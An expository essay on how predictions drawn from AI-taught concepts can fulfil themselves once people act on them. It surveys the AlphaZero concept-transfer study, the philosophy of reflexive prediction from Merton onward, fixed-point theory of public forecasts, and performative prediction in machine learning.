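# Self-fulfilling predictions from AI-taught concepts that people act on

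## How people test a concept they learned from an AI

A self-fulfilling prediction is one that becomes more likely to come true because people believe it or act on it. AI is a new source of such predictions. A system trained on a lot of data can pick up regularities that no person has noticed, and researchers have begun to extract these regularities and teach them to people. People usually test such a lesson by trying it on new cases. But if the learners also make decisions that affect those cases, a good result may mean either that the lesson was right or that people believed it and made it come true.

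A concept here is a way of sorting cases that lets people predict something about them. An AI has taught someone a concept if, after studying the AI's examples or explanations, they can sort new cases much as the AI would. A held-out test checks predictions on cases that nobody used to find or teach the concept. Adoption begins when decision-makers start acting on the concept's predictions.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

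The clearest example comes from chess. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for concepts that human players lack.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that plays out possible continuations. For each position the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. The team wanted a direction in the network's internal activations along which the chosen line scores at least as high as the rejected one at every step. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for those of the rejected line. The concept is then the vector v that solves:

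minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so v contains little beyond what the comparison needs. For plans that work by avoiding something, the team reversed the inequality. To find ideas that weren't elementary, they used positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version disagreed about the best move.

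Most of the resulting vectors were not useful for teaching. To find the useful ones, the team took an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions typical of a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Snapshots trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, which suggests that the selected positions contained something specific. The team then kept only the concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

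Four leading grandmasters then took a test in three phases. First, each solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but with no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
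|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching to 24 out of 51 after it. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The marking was fairly strict. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier and longer version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) report that they marked a correct move as wrong if the player's written notes gave a mistaken reason for it.

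Four players is a small sample, and the team offers the result only as a proof of concept. They also concede that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, though they doubt that players this strong are easy to prime. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to test for priming, but the team ran that comparison only on the student network. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a more demanding criterion, which is that a machine's explanations must raise people's performance on new cases above what they achieve by learning from examples on their own.

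### Two things a good score can mean

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general version of this kind of test for large language models (LLMs). It treats a machine concept as a function f that gives a value c to an input x, or to an input together with the model's output y. The concept might be "the model would refuse this request" or "this position shows superhuman chess concept 23". A person studies the concept with the model's help, then sees new inputs and guesses the value for each. The paper measures the person's understanding by the accuracy of those guesses against f(x, y). When nobody can query f, it uses results in the task itself, such as whether a chess player's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, goes up.

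Prediction is a good test of understanding because a learner can't pass it by repeating an explanation. The learner has to be tested directly, since the AI's own ability is a poor guide to what the learner understands. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 118 people work out strategies with a language model and then carry them out alone. Models with higher benchmark scores tended to prepare people better, but the relationship was inconsistent and had large exceptions.

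The test that Kim and colleagues propose counts an answer as right if it matches the answer the model would give, so a person who has learned to predict a mistaken model perfectly gets full marks. The chess study likewise counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move. The team addressed the quality of those moves separately, keeping a position only if AlphaZero's evaluation agreed with the results when it played the position out against itself. They also threw out trivial positions with a theoretically known answer, such as those in endgame databases that list the result of perfect play.

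One drawn endgame shows that a move can be sound against perfect play but a poor choice against a human. AlphaZero pushed a pawn and forced the draw at once. A grandmaster called this the worst practical choice, because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong.

A held-out test can show whether a person has learned the AI's concept, by comparing their answers with the AI's labels, or whether the concept matches reality, by checking it against outcomes or the best available substitute. Press and Golubev (2026) ran a test of the second kind in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They had language models write chess ideas as small programs that return true or false for a position, then scored the programs on unseen positions, using the chess engine Stockfish to judge which side stood better. Some of those positions were near misses, which closely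 resembled the good examples but lacked the advantage. In one illustration, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good and bad examples but failed on a near miss. Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well an idea distinguishes good positions from bad ones, not whether the idea matches the engine's internal reasoning.

People in science and medicine usually care about whether a concept is true of the world, which is harder to establish than whether it is true of the model. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) says that interpretability research, which reverse-engineers how AI models work, interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". In one study it gives as an example, the attention patterns in a biological model turned out to reflect which genes are active together, not which genes control which.

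The interpretability company Goodfire examined Pleiades, an AI model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the model relied heavily on the length of the fragments, which earlier work had not linked to the disease. To see whether this was a finding about Alzheimer's as well as about the model, the researchers built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone, using data from 81 people, and tried it on 25 people from a separate cohort. It scored an AUC of 0.78. The AUC measures how well predictions rank cases that have the outcome above cases that do not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 0.95, so the true figure could be close to chance or close to perfect.

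Goodfire also warns that fragment length may predict the disease either because it tracks real pathology or because it correlates with confounders. A confounder is a third factor that influences both the sign and the outcome, so the two occur together even though neither causes the other. Age is an obvious candidate because it raises the risk of Alzheimer's and could plausibly alter a blood sample. This is a good reason to match patients and healthy controls by age, as was done in the training data. Another remedy is statistical adjustment, which in its simplest form means comparing only people who are alike in the suspected factor. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) extracted clinical concepts from medical AI models and adjusted for confounders in a similar way. After adjustment, associations that merely reflected general illness weakened, and several signals specific to particular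 diseases emerged.

### Where belief cannot change the answer

Confounding can mislead people even when their actions don't change what they are studying. Self-fulfilling predictions are a different problem, because people help make the prediction true by acting on it. Some fields don't have this problem. In chess, the rules determine whether a position is winning with best play, so an unsound sacrifice would still be unsound even if every player believed in it. Machine-checked mathematics is safe for the same reason. A proof checker is a program that tests each step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, and its result doesn't depend on how many mathematicians expected the theorem to be true.

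*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which adopting a strategy could not change how well it worked. The researchers paid 1,155 people to find profitable routes through networks in which the best strategy was to accept early losses. In groups made up only of humans, one participant out of 600 discovered it. In 15 other groups, the first generation included three machine players that had learned the strategy, and later generations could learn by watching earlier players. In nine of those groups, human players still used the strategy in every later generation, after the machines had gone. Every network was new, so each attempt tested the strategy on a case the player hadn't seen. The experimenters had fixed the payoffs in advance, so other people's use of the strategy didn't affect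 what it earned.

Even in chess, where adopting a concept doesn't change the truth about a position, it can change some of what people measure. An Elo rating depends on results against other players, and a new idea may stop winning games once opponents have learned it too. Elo, the fallback measure that Kim and colleagues suggest, is therefore a little more affected by adoption than the direct measure.

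In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that automate research, King (2026) writes that nature "is honest": the physical world does not try to deceive an experimenter, whereas people in business, politics and war may. This is an advantage for science, but predictions can fulfil themselves without deceit. A lender who refuses credit to a bank because a pattern marks it as risky acts in good faith, and the refusal can still cause the bank to fail. In medicine, a prognosis has no direct effect on a tumour, but if doctors treat a patient less aggressively because the outlook seems poor, the patient may die sooner. In public policy, a government that expects a district to decline may stop investing there and so hasten the decline. In all these fields, the outcome depends partly on how people act after hearing the prediction.

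### An invented example: one thousand banks

In this invented example, an AI teaches lenders a pattern in the accounts of banks that sell a certain financial product. Of 1,000 such banks, the pattern flags 100 as likely to fail. The product is too new for anyone to check the pattern against failures from earlier years. Lenders trust the AI and stop lending to the flagged banks.

In world A, the pattern doesn't reflect any real weakness. If lenders ignored it, 5% of the banks would fail, whether flagged or not. But losing credit is dangerous for any bank, and 30% of the flagged banks fail once lenders cut them off. In world B, the pattern reflects a real weakness, and 30% of the flagged banks fail whatever lenders do. In both worlds, 5% of the other 900 banks fail.

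| | World A (empty pattern) | World B (real weakness) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged banks that fail if lenders ignore the pattern | 5 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Flagged banks that fail after adoption | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Unflagged banks that fail | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |

Once lenders have adopted the pattern, they see only the last two rows, which are identical. The first row now shows what would have happened to the same banks if lenders had acted differently. It implies that the lesson caused 25 banks to fail in world A but none in world B, where it may have saved lenders a good deal of money.

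The standard measures of accuracy are all the same in both worlds. Suppose the AI had given each flagged bank a 30% chance of failure and each of the others 5%. Its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would be perfect in both. The AUC would be about 0.66 in both, although in world A it would have been exactly 0.5 if lenders had done nothing.

Held-out tests also fail to distinguish the two worlds. If examiners ask lenders to apply the pattern to new accounts, the lenders may flag exactly the banks the AI would flag. That would show that they learned the concept, but it would be equally true in both worlds. If analysts set aside 300 of the banks at random and look at them only at the end, they should find about 9 failures among 30 flagged banks and 13 or 14 among the other 270. They should find this in either world, because lenders had already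 acted on the flags for those banks. Adjusting for confounders won't expose world A either. Flagged banks still fail more often than unflagged banks of the same size and age, because lenders are responding to the flag itself.

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems store each piece of knowledge with the conditions under which it holds and the evidence behind it. An accurate entry for the pattern would need the condition "only while lenders act on it" in world A but not in world B. To know which entry to write, somebody has to learn about the missing first row of the table, for instance by withholding the flags from some lenders and watching what happens to their banks.

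## What makes a prediction self-fulfilling, and whether it is then true

The sociologist Merton (1948) coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an imaginary bank, the Last National Bank, in 1932. The bank is solvent and can quickly turn many of its assets into cash, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so when the first depositors rush to withdraw their savings, the others have good reason to join them. The bank then fails, which makes the initially false rumour true.

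Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the belief come true. He contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit. He also warns of a "reign of error", because whoever made the prediction can point to the outcome as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote he mentions the opposite case, a self-defeating prediction, which fails because it changes people's behaviour.

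Real bank runs have seldom been as clear as Merton's example. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviews studies of American banks from before federal deposit insurance. Runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals. In the panic of 1893, banks that suspended and later reopened were statistically indistinguishable from banks that never closed. But there is little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail for good. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed already differed fundamentally from the survivors. Solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances, kept confidence in them. So a bank's failure after a run doesn't show that the run caused it.

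Biggs also sees a problem with the word "false" in Merton's definition. Suppose police attack an unruly crowd because they expect violence, and the crowd fights back. It is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand, but the police's expectation still led to the fight, because the crowd would have dispersed quietly if they had held back. Biggs therefore refers to beliefs that are false or arbitrary. A belief is arbitrary if a different belief could have replaced it and led to a different result.

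### Definitions and the cases that break them

In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck took up the idea under the name "reflexive predictions", which covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating ones. One of his examples is an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut never comes. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out Buck's four conditions for a reflexive prediction:

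- It would have come out differently, true instead of false or the reverse, if it had been private instead of public, or public instead of private.
- Its being public or private was causally necessary for people to hold the beliefs that mattered.
- People believed it and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
- Something about its publicity, or about the effects of that publicity, was abnormal or at least unexpected.

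The last condition plausibly excludes cases such as a railway timetable, which comes true partly because the staff follow it. Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, thought Buck was right to rely on a distinction between normal and disturbed conditions. But under the last condition, whether a prediction counts as self-fulfilling depends on what observers expect, even though a bank run that everyone expected would do just as much damage.

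Harel objects that Buck looks at publicity when he should look at belief. A theory of wheat prices may be in print for years while farmers dismiss it, then begin to affect their planting when they come to believe it, even though its publicity hasn't changed.

George Romanos replaced the four conditions with a single one in 1973. On his account, a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words or spreads it helps make it true or false. In Harel's counterexample, a scientist's theory predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in a given period. Without publication, the prediction would be too high. But the scientist publishes it in a journal, and newspaper editors report it because they think their readers will find it interesting. The editors have no opinion on whether it is correct, and may not understand it. Their reports raise the total to exactly the predicted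 number. By Romanos's definition, this prediction fulfilled itself, although nobody believed it or acted on what it said.

In another version, a scholar predicts the number of papers in a group of open journals and publishes the prediction in one of them. Without the scholar's own paper, the total would have been one short of the prediction. These cases are contrived, but they show that a prediction can change its outcome without anyone accepting it.

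In *Reflexive Measurement*, Michelson (2023) uses a slightly different criterion, which is whether people are aware of the science that studies them. Suppose a researcher counting cars at a junction changes the traffic by repeatedly stepping on the cable that powers the traffic light. Michelson doesn't count this effect as reflexive, because the drivers don't know about the study. Now suppose a central bank chairman reads out the annual forecast in ancient Sumerian. Nobody understands it, but investors may lose confidence in the bank. Michelson counts this case as reflexive, but Harel would exclude it as well as the first, because the investors are reacting to the performance and not to the forecast.

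Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, raises a different objection to Romanos's account. Romanos counts a prediction as self-fulfilling if announcing it is enough to bring the event about. But the event might have happened anyway, in which case announcing the prediction made no difference to whether it came true. Kopec therefore defines a *strongly reflexive* prediction as one whose spread is enough to change it from false to true or from true to false.

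Kopec then shows with an example that this repair is too strict. Smith and Jones are running for president, and Smith leads by nine votes among people who have made up their minds. Ten others will each toss a coin, voting for Smith on heads and Jones on tails. Jones can win only if all ten coins land tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Now Smith can win only if all ten coins land heads. The announcement has raised Jones's chances from below 0.1% to above 99.9%, but Jones could still lose, so the prediction is not strongly reflexive. Kopec therefore adds the category of *weakly reflexive* predictions, which change the probability of the event when they spread. If the probability goes up, the prediction is weakly self-fulfilling.

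Probability works less well for quantities than for events that either happen or don't, such as a bank failure. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) shows this with an economics experiment. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames tested the prediction that self-interested people will contribute nothing to a shared good. Most groups gave between 40% and 60% of their resources, but economics graduate students gave only about 20%. Some researchers think studying economics makes people more selfish, while others think selfish people choose to study it.

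In Lowe's simplified case, the experimenters tell only some of the participants the prediction. Those participants then give 20%, while the rest give about 50%. The informed participants are now much closer to the prediction, but the chance that everyone gives exactly nothing is still close to zero, so the prediction is hardly self-fulfilling by Kopec's measure. Lowe prefers to ask whether using a piece of science makes the world fit it more closely than it otherwise would have. This is close to an idea that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie applies to financial models. Lowe admits that it doesn't settle how to measure the fit or how much the fit must increase to count.

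By Harel's own definition, a theory is self-fulfilling for a group of people if four conditions hold. First, an earlier prediction that people derived from the theory was false, and a later prediction of the same quantity was true. Second, the group believed the later prediction. Third, that belief explains what they did. Fourth, what they did was enough to make the later prediction true.

Harel compares two periods because nobody can observe what would have happened if people had not believed the theory. A theory that failed before anyone believed it and succeeded afterwards deserves suspicion. But other things may have changed between the two periods, and a new concept, like the pattern in the invented banking example, may have no earlier record. Requiring people's actions to be enough to make the prediction true also brings back the coin-tosser problem. Harel acknowledges that the definition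 covers only the strong kind and that a probabilistic version could cover the weak kind.

The most useful approach for testing concepts combines Kopec's probabilities with Harel's focus on how people respond, and counts action as well as belief. A loan officer who must follow an AI's flags can help cause a bank to fail without believing the flags mean anything.

### A true prediction from a bad theory

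Kopec's paper opens with an economist whose theories predict that Smith's bank will soon collapse. The theories are worthless, and the bank would be fine if the economist kept quiet. The economist publishes, the customers panic and the bank collapses. The prediction was true, even though the theories are still worthless.

A prediction can come true even if the theory behind it is false, because the prediction is about a particular case and the theory is a general claim. In Harel's example, the "All ravens are black" theory predicts that the next raven John sees will be black. If a friend catches a white raven and dyes it black before John sees it, the prediction comes true, but the theory is still false.

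Under this distinction, a concept such as the pattern in the banking example is general, and applying it to one bank produces a prediction about that bank. When lenders cut off credit and the bank fails, they make the prediction true, as the friend does with the dye. Whether the failure is also evidence for the concept depends on how likely the failure would have been if the concept were wrong, which Kopec works out with likelihood ratios.

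### Three questions about a concept

Calling a concept "right" can mean several things, and it helps to ask about them separately:

1. Would the concept predict if nobody acted on it?
2. Does it predict once people do act on it?
3. Does acting on it lead to better outcomes?

A concept is *adoption-independent* if its predictions hold whether or not anyone acts on them, as with the orbit of Halley's comet. It is *adoption-dependent* if its predictions hold only because people act on them. Some concepts are neither, such as the wheat economist's theory, which predicts prices well only until farmers start to use it.

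Merton's rumour predicted the bank's failure only because depositors believed it, and they were worse off as a result. But adoption-dependent beliefs can also do good. Biggs cites research in which ultrasound equipment relieved muscular pain just as well when it was switched off. The belief that the machine is treating the pain predicts relief, and patients do feel better, although the ultrasound contributes nothing.

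A concept can also be useful because its predictions fail. Harel imagines a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. If people respond by inventing a way to deflect it, the prediction will turn out false, and everyone will be glad that the physicist published it.

A concept that is accurate whether or not people adopt it may still do harm. Suppose a bank is certain to fail within a year, and a pattern in its accounts shows this. If lenders learn the pattern and withdraw at once, the bank fails this week, before anyone can arrange an orderly sale. The pattern correctly predicted the failure, but acting on it made the losses larger. An outcome can also be better for some people and worse for others. When farmers avoid a wheat glut, they get a higher price, which bakers have to pay.

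Success after adoption may not last, either. In 1920 Charles Ponzi promised investors in Boston a 50% profit in 45 days, supposedly from trading postal reply coupons between countries. Biggs recounts that Ponzi never tried to make the trades and paid early investors with money from later ones. For some months the belief that the scheme paid high returns was accurate, since investors did receive the money. In July about 20,000 people invested, and the scheme collapsed within weeks.

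How well a concept predicts after people adopt it can also depend on who promotes it. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen points out that an unknown person's forecast of a bank failure will probably do nothing, while the same forecast from a well-known economic think tank might start a run. A claim's effect depends on how many people hear it, whether they accept it and how relevant it is to them. These factors don't affect whether the bank would have failed if everyone had ignored the forecast.

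### Whether a concept made true by use is simply true

Someone might reply that it doesn't matter what would happen if nobody had adopted the concept. People live in a world where the concept is in use, and if its predictions hold there, it is true.

Money is the best example for this view. A banknote buys bread because the baker expects other people to accept it, and it would be strange to say that the note only seems to have value. Similarly, each driver in Britain keeps left because the others do. Even Merton's bank was stable only because depositors believed in its promises, so the rumour replaced one self-sustaining belief with another.

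The sociologist Michel Callon has extended this idea to economics. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, traces it to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that saying "I bet you sixpence" makes a bet rather than reporting one. Such a remark is neither true nor false. It works or fails depending on the circumstances, and Austin called its success "felicity". Callon holds that economic theories also help create what they describe, and that their truth depends on felicity rather than on referring to something that already exists.

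The philosopher of science Ian Hacking noticed that people, unlike electrons, react to the categories that experts put them in. A category such as child abuse carries a moral judgement, and people who learn that it applies to them may embrace it or resist it. As Harel summarises Hacking's account, their reactions change what people in the category are like, so researchers have new facts to learn, and by the time they have learned them the category has changed again. Hacking called these *looping effects*. After one turn of the loop, the experts' description may fit habits and attitudes that are real even though the description helped to produce them.

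Lowe recounts a dispute over a paper by Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton (2005), who argued that economic theories can become self-fulfilling by shaping institutions and norms. For example, teaching people that everyone is selfish may make selfishness seem appropriate. Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss objected that strong versions of this claim threaten the idea of science as an attempt to understand and predict objective reality. Ferraro and his colleagues answered that tests of such theories need to look closely at the mechanisms that can make a false theory appear true. Felin and Foss then asked how scientists should choose between theories, if not by their truth, when theories help create the reality that makes them true. But Ferraro and his colleagues had already given up the strongest form of the claim, because their answer about testing assumes that a theory can be false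 even while its predictions succeed.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki explains why this is possible. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances is itself making a promise, and nothing further has to happen. But an economic model can make the economy behave like the model only if people use it and their use has effects. These are ordinary causes, so anyone can be mistaken about them. In the same way, saying that a bank is insolvent empties its vaults only if depositors withdraw their money.

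Merton's main example shows the harm such a mistake can do. White trade unionists in the United States excluded Black workers, whom they regarded as strikebreakers by nature. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers who could not join a union accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation. Where unions later admitted Black workers, those workers virtually stopped breaking strikes. The unionists had predicted behaviour fairly well, but they were wrong about its cause, so they chose a policy of exclusion that kept the problem going.

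Biggs adds a condition to Merton's definition that separates a self-fulfilling prophecy from a convention. At least some of the people involved must get cause and effect backwards, thinking that their belief merely reflects the facts. British drivers follow a convention, because they know that they drive on the left because everyone else does, and they switch sides when they reach France. The unionists, by contrast, would have wrongly predicted that admitting Black workers would fill the unions with strikebreakers.

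Whether a concept made true by use is "simply true" therefore depends on what it claims. In the invented world where the pattern reflects no real weakness, "banks with this pattern fail while lenders act on it" is true, but "banks with this pattern are weak" is false. The first statement lets a reader predict that the failures will end when lenders stop acting on the pattern. Someone who also believes the second will expect the banks to keep failing, and will look for the cause in the banks' accounts instead of in the lenders' behaviour.

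Hacking's cases are harder to settle in this way, because the effects of a belief can outlast it. Merton notes that Mississippi spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, while its politicians cited the small number of Black doctors as proof of inferiority. If everyone had dropped the belief overnight, adults whom the schools had failed would still have been poorly educated. Predictions based on a concept can therefore stay accurate for years after people stop acting on it, even if the concept is wrong about the cause. Biggs also questions whether the belief drove the spending at all, or merely excused a hostility that would have had the same result without it.

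Van Basshuysen observes that there is no settled view of what makes a scientific claim good when the claim changes its own subject. In the later book *Self-Fulfilling Science* (2021), Lowe rejects the idea that self-fulfilment is incompatible with scientific success, and sees the real difficulty in evaluating theories and in underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one theory. Biggs's example of a teacher and a student shows how severe this difficulty can be. The student gets better teaching and does well if the teacher thinks they are gifted, but does badly if the teacher thinks they are mediocre. In the extreme case, where either belief would come true once the teacher acted on it, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but the teacher can still ask which would leave the student better off.

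## Performative prediction: forecasts that change the data they are scored on

*Performative prediction* means any prediction that influences the outcome it is about, whether it makes that outcome more or less likely. In the extreme version of Biggs's classroom example, whatever the teacher believes comes true. Twenty years before Merton's paper, the economist Oskar Morgenstern described the opposite extreme, in which no published forecast can come true.

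Morgenstern had been studying the business forecasts that economists at Harvard drew from three curves of economic data. In a 1928 book, he argued that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014) describes Morgenstern's analogy with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who each try to guess what the other will do. Each knows that the other is guessing too, so each has a reason to revise every guess he makes. Morgenstern thought the problem got worse with more than two people. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he saw it as an obstacle to all forecasts of social events, but not of natural ones.

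### Why some public forecast usually comes true

Morgenstern's conclusion turned out to be too strong. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. They asked when a public forecast can still be right after people react to it, and showed that this is possible for price forecasts. Herbert Simon showed the same that year for election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog.

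Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1. The response function R gives the outcome R(p) that follows when someone publishes the forecast p. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p, which makes p a *fixed point* of R.

The difference d(p) = R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no breaks, then d is continuous too. By the intermediate value theorem, d must then equal zero at some p from 0 to 1. At that point R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true.

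A forecast can come true even when people react strongly against it. Suppose there would be a wheat glut of 0.9 if economists predicted none, and that farmers cut the glut by 0.08 for every 0.1 that economists predict. If economists predict 0.9, farmers plant so little that the glut is only 0.18. But if economists predict 0.5, farmers cut the glut by 0.4, which leaves 0.5 and makes the forecast correct.

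The argument fails if R jumps. Suppose a government prevents a crisis whenever the published risk is at least 0.5 and otherwise lets it happen. Then R(p) is 1 for every forecast below 0.5 and 0 for all others. The difference d drops from just above 0.5 to −0.5 and is never zero, so no forecast comes true.

Only a downward jump in R can make every forecast wrong. If a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, R can jump upwards but not downwards. Its graph starts at or above the line y = p and ends at or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Morgenstern's worry is therefore justified only when people react to a higher forecast in a way that suddenly lowers the outcome.

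Forecasters can partly overcome the problem of downward jumps by randomising. In the crisis example, a forecaster could toss a coin to choose between a value just above 0.5 and one just below it. The crisis would then happen half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves a much more general result of this kind, which does not assume continuity and gives forecasts that pass every test in a set chosen beforehand. Perdomo also gives an efficient way to find such forecasts from data, whereas the 1954 papers proved only that a correct forecast exists.

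Finding the correct forecast can be hard in practice. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know R, which includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. If half the farmers ignore the economists, both R and the correct forecast change. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

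### Several correct forecasts for one event

There may also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose an agency publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and depositors react in such a way that the true probability is

y = 3p² − 2p³

The forecast is right if 3p² − 2p³ = p, which rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0. So a forecast of 0, 0.5 or 1 would be right if the agency published it, even though these forecasts contradict each other. If the agency publishes 0, depositors stay calm and the bank is safe, but if it publishes 1, they all run and the bank is certain to fail.

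The forecast of 0.5 is unstable. If the agency publishes 0.6 instead, the true probability becomes 0.648. If it then publishes 0.648 for a similar bank, the true probability rises to about 0.716, and repeating the correction moves the forecast towards 1. Starting from 0.4, the same procedure moves it towards 0. A small early mistake can therefore determine which forecast the agency ends up with. As with Biggs's teacher, the agency can't use accuracy to choose between 0 and 1, although depositors would certainly prefer 0.

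Palacio-Vera explains how such cases arise with two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when no correct private forecast is, and the forecaster then needs credibility more than knowledge.

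Suppose lenders to the invented banks from the first section cut off any bank whose published risk is at least 10%. In world A, where the pattern reflects no real weakness, a forecast of 5% for the flagged banks would come true because lenders would keep lending, and a forecast of 30% would come true because they would stop. In world B, where the weakness is real, only the forecast of 30% would come true.

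### Models that produce their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought these ideas into machine learning. Standard theory assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. But a lender may charge a higher interest rate to someone a model rates as risky, which makes that person more likely to default. The lender's staff may notice only that the data have shifted, and retrain the model on newer data.

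The framework describes a model by its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Its main new idea is the *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results when people use model θ. The data include the features that the model takes as input and the outcomes it predicts, and either can change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) illustrates both cases with hospitals. A system for sorting emergency patients may change which patients arrive, while the link between symptoms and illness stays the same. A warning that a patient is likely to return to hospital may prompt follow-up care that prevents the return, which changes the link between patients' features and whether they return.

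For a simple example, suppose an agency publishes the same probability of failure, θ, for each of a large number of similar banks. Depositors react, and the true probability becomes

0.3 + 0.5θ

If the agency publishes 0, 30% of the banks fail, and if it publishes 1, 80% fail. The model here is just the published number θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability 0.3 + 0.5θ.

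The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and φ,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters. W is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no event, it is simply the difference between the two probabilities. In the banking example, raising the forecast by 0.1 raises the failure rate by 0.05, so ε = 0.5.

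To score a model, the framework uses a loss, such as the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for a failure and 0 for survival. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss on its own data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model can be the best in two ways. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model's use produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is scored on the data that its own use would produce.

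In the banking example, the best fit to any set of data is the observed failure rate, so a forecast is stable exactly when it equals the rate it produces. Solving θ = 0.3 + 0.5θ gives a stable forecast of 0.6. When a model predicts a single number like this, a stable model is the same as a fixed point of the 1954 theory. Most machine-learning models have to fit many different cases with a restricted formula, so a stable model may fit some cases badly, as long as no other model of the same kind does better overall.

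Perdomo and colleagues give another example in which a category affects the forecast. Each case has a feature X that is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts that the event has probability ½ + θX, and its actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the real difference the category makes, and εθ is the difference people add by reacting to the forecast. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

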